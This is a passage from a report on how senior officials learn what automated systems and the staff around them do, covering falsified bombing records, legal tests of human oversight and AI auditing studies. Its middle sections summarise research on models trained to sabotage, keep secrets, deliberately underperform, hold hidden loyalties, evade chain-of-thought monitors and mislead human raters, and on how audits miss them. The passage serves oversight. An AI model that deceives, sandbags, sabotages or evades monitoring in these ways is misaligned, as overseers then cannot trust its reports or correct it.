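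### Cambodia: false entries before the computer

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that someone had "fixed" the Pentagon's computers to turn genuine reports of air strikes in Cambodia into false ones. Senior officials believed the false reports, he wrote, because they came from a computer.

Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1973 described how military records were deliberately falsified to hide the bombing of Cambodia, a neutral country. American B-52s flew more than 3,600 secret missions there from March 1969 to May 1970. Hal Knight, an Air Force major at a radar site in South Vietnam, received the real coordinates by courier and used them to guide the planes. He then burned the papers and reported that the bombs had fallen on targets in South Vietnam. Accurate reports went through a separate secret channel to the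 few people allowed to see them.

So people falsified the ordinary records before a Pentagon computer received them. Knight's evidence doesn't support the claim that software converted true reports into false ones. But Weizenbaum was right about the consequences. When senators asked for bombing figures in 1973, the Pentagon sent data that omitted the secret raids, and officials said the staff who compiled the data did not know about the other records. Robert Seamans, the civilian head of the Air Force during the raids, had not been told either.

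Weizenbaum also quoted Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's most senior military officer, who complained that "we have become slaves to these damned computers". The complaint was convenient because it drew attention away from the people who had ordered two sets of records.

The New York Times reported the raids in May 1969, but the official records contradicted the story. Knight wrote to Senator William Proxmire in January 1973, after leaving the Air Force, and the Pentagon admitted the raids that July. His superiors could have stopped him much more easily while he was still serving. He also had to rely on memory, because he had destroyed the papers himself.

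### What the official can tell from her desk

The cases differ in who knew what the system was doing, but in each one the answer depended on someone the senior official did not rely on for her usual reports.

| Case | What raised suspicion | What settled it | Time from first harm or false record | Who could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance framework | A remark by government lawyers | Their advice, then the Ombudsman | 2 years to the pause | The agencies, which supplied the facts |
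| Robodebt | Internal legal advice | Court cases | Over 4 years | Officials who dropped debts and left advice in draft |
| Horizon | Disputed shortfalls | Testimony and documents in court | Nearly 20 years | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
| Cambodia | A newspaper report | A radar officer's testimony | Over 4 years | Military superiors |

When something is wrong, officials may still get a reassuring report for at least three reasons. The system may produce false information, as Horizon did when it showed shortfalls that did not exist. People may use a system to mislead, as the officers did when they ordered false bombing records. Or the system may have a fault that nobody has noticed, like the missing discretion. More than one of these can happen in the same case. Horizon's errors misled managers at first, and those who learned of the errors then let others go on believing the accounts.

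From her desk, the official usually can't tell these apart or distinguish them from a system that works. A monthly count of cancelled payments looks the same whether or not officials considered each person's circumstances. If she phones fifty of the people affected, she may learn that nobody did, but the calls won't tell her whether her staff knew. This matters because staff who made an honest mistake are the best people to help repair it, while staff who concealed one should not be in charge of investigating it.

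An independent log of tests, based on the disclosure models, can help test for concealment if it also covers complaints and legal advice, including unfinished drafts. Such a log would have exposed the Clayton Utz draft and the IT error that DEWR's technicians found in 2020. It would have contained nothing about the missing discretion before September 2023, because nobody had recorded the problem. To find that kind of fault, someone has to compare real decisions with the law without relying on the agency's account of what the law requires.

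Neither method works well against people who keep false records and destroy the true ones. The official then needs a witness to the events, such as a claimant with a bank statement or a major at a radar site, and the witness needs a way to reach her without going through the people involved.

Some senior officials also prefer not to know. The Robodebt commission had to decide whether people had overlooked the warnings or avoided them because it was convenient. It could do so because it had the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. An official's claim that nobody told her is weak evidence by itself, particularly if she never asked. The times in the table also probably look better than the full record would, because they come only from cases that somebody eventually uncovered.

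## Tests of whether AI models leave things out and whether examiners can tell

The previous section described briefings, written by people, that left senior officials uninformed. Agencies can now have a language model write their briefings. Suppose the head of a benefits agency asks a model for a monthly briefing on refused claims, and the briefing doesn't mention that the agency is refusing women who return from maternity leave. She can't tell from the text why this is missing, but the reason determines whether questioning the model would help.

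| Why the fact is missing | Would questioning the model reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the model, because the files record the leave as unemployment | No | Telephone calls to refused claimants |
| The model received it, but the summary lost it | Often, if she knows what to ask about | Comparing the briefing with the files |
| The contractor running the model told it not to mention the problem | Perhaps not | Reading the contractor's instructions |
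| Training rewarded reassuring answers | Not reliably | Cases with a known right answer |

Researchers can test a model only on material they give it, so their tests can't show how often facts fail to reach a model in a real agency. The inquiries are better evidence on this. The files did not mention the missing discretion, so even a perfectly candid model working from them could not have told the head of Australia's employment department about it.

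### What summaries lose

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader in the summary. For example, an agency's evaluation might find that 60% of claimants in three pilot offices preferred a new form, and a summary might turn this into "claimants prefer the new form". A minister who read only the summary wouldn't learn that 40% did not prefer it, or that only three offices took part.

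In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests of AI summaries, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Asking for accuracy didn't help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o gave 65 of them a broad conclusion when simply asked for summaries, and 80 when told to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the three Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect, so an agency's choice of model can matter more than its instructions.

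People also simplify when they summarise, but less than these models did. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of medical articles than in summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for doctors.

The measure counts a change from the past tense to the present, which will seldom mislead an official, but it doesn't count a dropped fact if the conclusion gets no broader. The models tested date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models. Still, the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem.

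#### Finding what isn't there

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no sentence to check against the file, so their method starts from the file instead. Suppose a claimant's file mentions eight months of parental leave. The method changes "eight" to other numbers, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much less likely a language model would be to produce that summary from the altered file. The change should make a clear difference if the summary covers the leave, and little difference if it doesn't. Karkehabadi and colleagues say the main remaining difficulty is "semantic invariance", which roughly means getting the test to ignore changes that don't affect the meaning.

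Someone still has to decide which facts belong in the summary. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that checks AI-written summaries of hospital records. The tool estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of a patient's record, and separately rates whether the summary states it directly, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out. A sentence that a clinician would be likely to include but the summary leaves out is a probable omission. Staff can choose how many of these to review.

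The tool learns what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, so it will tend to leave out what they overlooked. If caseworkers rarely mentioned parental leave, a similar tool for benefit files would learn to treat it as unimportant. Both methods also need the full source, so an agency's staff could use them before a briefing goes out, but an official who receives only the briefing could not.

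#### Summaries of summaries

A briefing for a senior official often condenses many reports, and it can lose important facts even if every report includes them. This happened in a test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test transcripts, a summary of each transcript, and an overall report and average scores for each model.

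A human auditor with access to all of this classified the five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall reports and averages exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports left out most of these findings, and the averages obscured the sabotage because they included many examples of merely odd behaviour.

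Senior officials usually see the overall report and the averages. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, and an official could similarly ask for the ten worst cases each month. The test was harder than a normal audit in one respect, because even the harmless versions behaved more strangely than Anthropic's released models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out in the averages.

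### Models with a secret to keep

A company that runs a chatbot can give it instructions that users never see. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested a similar setup in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one model never to reveal a coded instruction that it followed alongside the user's question. They trained others to use a secret word or the user's gender in their answers while denying that they had this information. These models learned to do both, so an official can't take a model's denial as proof that it lacks a piece of information.

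This shows that a contractor could make a model withhold information, much as people at the Post Office withheld information about Horizon, but not that any contractor does. A contract that lets the agency read the model's instructions would be better than questioning the model.

An aim that came from training is harder to find, because nobody may have written it down. In a blind audit Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden aim: to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Asking the model directly did not work, but methods that examine its internal activity could recover the aim, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026).

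Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator succeeded in only 13% of attempts, and that one of its weaknesses was sticking to an early theory. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%.

#### A larger test

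Testing an audit method on a single model can't show how well it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. This example is especially worrying for senior officials, because a system that treated them this way would hide its criticism from the people who most needed it.

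An AI investigator with an ordinary chat interface identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which let the investigator give the model many different unfinished texts and see how the model continued them. Such tools don't require access to a model's internals, only more control than most chat products give their users.

These rates reflect lenient scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. An official who brought a contractor ten accusations, nine of them false, would accomplish little. However, the investigator was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might do better.

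### What deeper access adds

In this test, tools for examining a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing. The tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points for models with stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that irrelevant results from a tool could distract the investigator from questions that would have worked.

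Checking a model's training data can reveal a hidden loyalty that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Examiners who questioned the models never found the loyalty unless they already knew which politician to ask about, and even then their detection rate was low. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out the examples that had taught the model its loyalty, although it was less precise when those examples made up a smaller share of the data.

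*AI Integrity* (2026) argues that questioning a model seems insufficient on its own for national security purposes, and recommends combining tests of the model's internals with audits of its training data. The results support this advice, though internal tests can make an audit worse if nobody knows how to interpret them. Training data may also help less when a harmful habit comes from thousands of ordinary examples instead of a small set that somebody planted.

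#### Suspecting the wrong model

An audit can also fail by accusing an honest system. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models and trained two of them to hide how well they could perform certain tasks. Examiners had 160 hours of working time to find those two. They could question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

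The examiners classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly suspected all three honest ones, which had harmless quirks that looked like evidence of underperformance. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing would do on average.

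The additional training was still useful, because a single worked example of a task was enough to restore the full performance of both underperforming models. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it didn't reliably show which models had been underperforming deliberately. An agency that only wants the best performance from a system may not need to know that.

#### What an official learns from questioning

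*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators of AI models can only submit questions and read the answers, and public officials are unlikely to have more access than professional auditors. Suppose one system in ten hides something important, and questioning exposes 35.5% of the systems that do and never raises a false alarm. If the head of an agency questions a system and finds nothing, the chance that it is hiding something falls from 10% to 6.7%. With the best tool in the larger test, it would fall to 4.5%. If the system has the kind of secret that questioning never reveals, the chance stays at 10%.

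The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the other rates come from models that researchers had trained to hide things. Secrets that arise by accident could be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to protect them, or harder, because they leave no distinctive set of examples behind. None of these tests found a model withholding information from a real government of its own accord. They show that a model can keep a secret from competent examiners, but not how many models in public agencies do so.

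### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, which are sometimes obvious. In Anthropic's sabotage test, one model referred in its chain of thought to its "hidden goal" of sabotaging the company.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this check had become less reliable for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It also sometimes escaped detection when asked to carry out sabotage.

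OpenAI stressed that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra reveals less there.

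The technical documentation OpenAI published with Astra describes the decline in the model's monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage about how OpenAI tested the model both with and without incentives to evade its monitors. An official reading such a report should first look at the results without those incentives, because they are closer to how an agency would use the model. The results with the incentives show how much the monitors would miss if the model tried to evade them.

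According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some outside experts worried more about future models than about Astra. Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same parts of the network several times, letting the model do more work between written steps. The experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

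Few senior officials will ever read a model's chain of thought. They depend on the developer to do it, so when chains of thought become harder to monitor, officials are left with a weaker safeguard that they can't replace. OpenAI similarly said that, for its own work, the results underline the need for audit methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Judging work one could not have done

Even an official who sees the whole answer may be unable to tell whether it is right. Developers face the same problem when they train models on human ratings, because raters can only reward what looks right to them.

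Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to earn approval from an automatic stand-in for human raters, then asked people to judge the answers. In one task, people were given a long passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the right one of two answers to a question about it. In the other, student programmers had ten minutes to judge a short program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

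The training made people approve the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often but barely made the work more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. In one version of the reading task, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

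Nobody had trained these AI models to deceive, but they learned to support wrong answers with evidence that was sometimes invented and sometimes merely selective, which is a form of omission. This is the best evidence that training can reward omission, as the disclosure models would predict for a sender who wants a high estimate.

It also casts some doubt on audits that look for planted secrets. A probe that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to sabotage in earlier research did no better than chance on these models. An audit method may therefore detect secrets that researchers planted but miss a habit that ordinary training produced.

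The study is two years old, and its models were tiny by current standards. Developers have since changed how they train models, so the percentages probably don't apply to a model an agency would buy today. The time limits also made judging harder, although Polish job counsellors had far less time for each question.

#### More convincing than experts

Newer research shows how persuasive current models can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities had AI models and people try to change the minds of British volunteers in text conversations. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation about it.

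The models persuaded people more than every group of human persuaders did. They outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters, who had spent about eight hours preparing, by 4.6. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, volunteers could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

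The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. With those limits, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. An agency could therefore reduce a model's influence by asking for shorter answers, though these may leave out more.

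The volunteers could hardly tell whether the claims were true. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match) with how strongly the volunteers felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An official should not take feeling well informed after a long exchange with a model as a sign that the information was correct.

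When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. This fading may protect a voter who has one such conversation before an election, but it protects an official less, because the official receives a new briefing every month and has to decide on it the same week.

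Officials also differ from the volunteers in ways that should help them. The volunteers discussed policy opinions, which often have no right answer, with a stranger whose claims they had little reason to check. A benefits official can open the file or phone the claimant. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among people who knew less. But prior knowledge narrowed the lead by less than a quarter, and the volunteers probably differed far less from one another in knowledge than an agency head does from a system that has processed every case in her agency.

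## What laws and courts accept as meaningful human involvement

Many laws rely on an official to catch a system's mistakes, even if she is badly placed to do so. Green surveyed 41 documents, ranging from national laws to manuals for US risk scores, and sorted them by their main requirement.

| Main requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
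| An official keeps discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions |
| Human input must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

An agency can get around a limit on "solely" automated decisions, read literally, by having someone click "approve". Requiring meaningful input is supposed to prevent this, but none of the seven documents defines it precisely. Green found three common elements: the official can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the system's output. He doubts that any of these makes officials reliable overseers, and notes that training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Agencies also tend to buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

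He also argues that these policies let agencies shift the blame. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they hadn't chosen the system.

Courts have also relied on human discretion. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own judgement. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that makes no difference is pointless.

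The example of the Allegheny County screeners suggests he is too pessimistic about oversight. But his argument about blame would hold even if oversight worked well, because the official at the end of the process still wouldn't have chosen the system. He would rather make agencies justify a system publicly before they use it.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It covers public agencies and companies, whether they use AI or hand-coded programs. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Agencies will mostly need the last exception.

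A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on the score and it plays a determining role in the result. In this case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

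The CJEU was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would explain the score, since SCHUFA would not have to and the bank lacked the information. A benefits office that receives fraud scores from a contractor could be in the same position as the bank. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an agency has to comply even if nobody complains.

It is less clear how strongly an official has to rely on a score. The judges set no percentage. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, they took the facts about reliance from the German court's description. The Polish job-centre profiles, which counsellors rarely changed, look much like SCHUFA's scores. But the ruling concerned a score that passed from one organisation to another, and courts may treat a score differently if it never leaves the agency.

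The test also depends on how much the system influences the decision, not on how careful the official is. If a system is nearly always right, a careful official will nearly always agree with it, and its output may still count as the decision. That seems reasonable, because the agency can keep using the system if a law permits automated decisions. The CJEU held that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

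#### Uber's human reviewers

A Dutch case is more relevant to reviewers inside a single organisation. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. Staff in Kraków had made the decisions without giving the drivers a chance to be heard.

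So an employer that relies on human review may have to prove that the review was real. A log with a name beside each decision would be weak evidence, and notes of a phone call or of a fact the reviewer checked would be better. The case concerned a company, but the court applied Article 22, which also binds public agencies.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal kept the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide how much a human reviewer must do.

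### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her poorly. The firm behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". A court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the firm had told her nothing more, and the dispute eventually reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

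According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer can demand that the firm describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

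This would help the woman in the maternity case a good deal. If the agency told her that she would have received the benefit had her file shown six months of unemployment or less, she could see immediately that it had counted her leave as unemployment. Publishing the program's code would help her less.

However, the right belongs to the person affected, not to the official who has to approve the output. An agency could show the official the same explanation, which might prevent the refusal, but the ruling does not require this. The customer's case also shows that enforcement can be slow. She won in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the firm had to tell her.

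### The AI Act, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem from the official's side. It classifies systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits as high-risk. The Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's outputs. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

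Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The agency must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated.

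Together, Articles 14 and 26 come close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, since they cover knowledge and power as well as formal authority. They set no minimum time per case, though "necessary support" could arguably include enough time. They also don't require the agency to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use before then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly. But public authorities must make their older systems comply, and the Act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030. Article 86 is outside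 the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so people probably can't use it before December 2027.

The same law relaxed a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures that support staff in learning about it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

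### Tests in other countries

Britain inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

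The Act also made such decisions easier to use. An agency may generally automate a significant decision if it tells people about it and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British agency whose human review turns out to be a formality therefore often faces less serious legal consequences than a German one.

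The UK data regulator's 2020 guidance, written for the earlier law, warned that a decision doesn't escape the rules just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. According to Green, both this guidance and the EU's warn that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. This gives managers a reason to ask staff for more overrides, even if these create more errors than they correct.

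#### The US budget office's "principal basis"

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if, for example, it decides who qualifies for benefits. They must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, they must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

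Froude argues that "principal basis" is the loophole that lets the Department of Homeland Security keep some tools out of the high-impact class, because an agency can always point to the human who made the final decision. But under the memo, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer shouldn't be enough to exclude a tool. The agency has to ask how much the output contributed to the decision, as the European judges did with SCHUFA.

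An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose official had only four minutes for her case couldn't sue under it on that ground.

#### A final decision by a human in Canada

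Canada's directive on automated decisions covers even simple rule-based programs, and it applies to tools that assist officials as well as those that replace them. It ranks systems by their likely impact. For the two highest levels, the 2021 version that Green quotes requires specific points at which a human can intervene and requires a human to make the final decision.

This requirement is stricter than the European rule in one respect, since an agency can't replace the human with other safeguards. But it concerns who makes the final decision, and an official can make that decision after reading only the system's recommendation.

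#### A tax letter that nobody decided to send

An Australian court has considered whether an output is a decision if nobody thought about it. In a December 2014 letter, the tax office told Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, that he could settle by paying about A$839,000 by the end of January, a sum that appeared to include the interest. He borrowed money and paid, but the tax office then told him he still owed interest. An official had entered some details into a computer, which produced the letter from a template, and he had not checked it before it went out.

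In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that no official had reached one about forgiving the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the law had to account for agencies delegating decisions to machines, and people should be able to rely on an official letter that looks like a decision.

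The majority's view seems to favour human control, because a computer can't exercise an official's power by accident, but it also lets an agency disown a letter it sent. A claimant may then struggle to challenge a refusal that is not legally a decision. Parliament can legislate to avoid this problem. Australia's social security law, for instance, treats a decision made by an approved computer program as one made by the head of the department.

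### An official who approves 120 outputs a day

Suppose a system has been trained on past cases to judge whether to grant a benefit, and an official checks its outputs. She is allowed to override the system but never has. She approves 120 outputs a day. At four minutes each, these take eight hours, which leaves no time for a break or a meeting. A twenty-minute phone call to one claimant takes as long as checking five cases.

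Over 220 working days she approves 26,400 outputs. If she overrode one output in 8,800 on average, the chance of a whole year without an override would be about 5%. So either the system is very rarely wrong, or she lets wrong outputs through. Most agencies would struggle to show that their system is that accurate.

| Test | Does her approval count as enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Yes | A person acts before the output takes effect |
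| Article 22, after the SCHUFA and Uber rulings | Probably not | The output has settled every case |
| UK 2025 Act | Doubtful | It depends on what she does in the four minutes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly | She has the authority, but perhaps not the support |
| US memo M-25-21 | Probably | Oversight must be "suitable", with no minimum time |
| Canada's directive | Yes | A human makes the final decision |
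| *Pintarich* | Yes, if she reads each case | She reaches a conclusion herself |

These are predictions, since no court has ruled on such an official, and some would change with more facts. Four minutes may be enough for a simple benefit if she sees the claimant's file, checks two or three facts each time and can set difficult cases aside for a colleague. Her approvals would then look meaningful under the British test, but not if she sees only a score and a button. The result under the Canadian requirement for a human decision would be the same in both situations.

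The AI Act and the American memo would not apply if the program followed only hand-coded rules. Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Polish profiling program were all of this kind, so laws and policies written for AI would have missed some of the worst documented failures. Data protection law and Canada's directive would still cover such software.

The refusals she signed may be correct even if her approval doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. If it doesn't count, the agency usually needs a legal basis for automating the decision and has to offer claimants more rights. Those rights help people who know about them and have time to use them. Twelve of the laws that Green surveyed let people request a human review after an automated decision. By then they may have gone without the money for weeks, and the reviewer may have the same four minutes for each case.

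These tests might not help staff in Australia's aged care system, because the aged care law bars them from overriding a funding level. Article 22 of the GDPR would at least require a route to human intervention, but Australia has no equivalent.

### What a senior official is entitled to know

Most of these rights belong to one person and concern one decision. A claimant can learn why the agency refused her, but not how many others it refused for the same reason. The head of the agency needs information about patterns across cases, which the law gives mainly to other people.

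Regulators have the strongest powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, which the CJEU quotes in the Austrian case, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. The AI Act gives its enforcement authorities similar powers over high-risk systems, including access to source code in some circumstances. A minister can't use these powers herself and has no right to direct the data protection authority, which must be independent. If she suspects that a contractor is hiding something, she can complain to the regulator but has to wait for it to act.

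Her agency, as the user of a high-risk system, will get instructions from the developer and will have to keep the logs. The logs can show how often staff reversed an output, but the system she wants to check generates them.

The American memo goes somewhat further for senior officials. Before an agency uses high-impact AI, someone who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and the reviewer's comments must reach the person who signs to accept the risk. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board chaired by an official at the level of deputy secretary. These requirements could have helped in a case like Robodebt, where legal doubts never reached the cabinet.

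However, the reviewer works for the same agency and reviews an assessment, not a sample of real decisions. Vought also tells agencies to let officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level", so the reviewer's comments may never reach the agency's leaders. If an agency can't examine a supplier's model, it may send the supplier test data and receive the results. The supplier would then be testing its own product and could withhold a bad result.

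Canada's directive deals with suppliers more directly. It has told departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems if an audit, investigation or court case requires it. A department with this right in its contract can check the supplier's claims about how the system performs, provided it has staff who can run the tests.

The US Inspector General Act of 1978 comes closest to a general entitlement, though it is older than any of these rules and doesn't mention AI. Under the Act, each major federal agency has an inspector general, who can see all of the agency's records and subpoena documents from contractors. The inspector must keep the head of the agency and Congress "fully and currently informed" about serious problems. This gives the agency head an independent source of information, and she can't easily suppress the reports because Congress receives them too. The arrangement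 works only as long as inspectors can report bad news without losing their jobs, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night.

National audit offices have similar access in many countries, but they usually report to parliament and choose their own subjects. Poland's auditors examined the profiling program only after job centres had used it for years. A minister who relied on that audit would have learned of the problem at about the same time as the public.

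## Measures meant to give officials real control, and how they performed

The laws in the previous section mostly require agencies to provide oversight and leave them to work out how. Researchers have tested several methods, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI either uses made-up checking tasks or offers theory without data. Some of the best evidence from real work comes from airports and hospitals, where staff don't judge benefit claims but regularly look for rare, serious problems.

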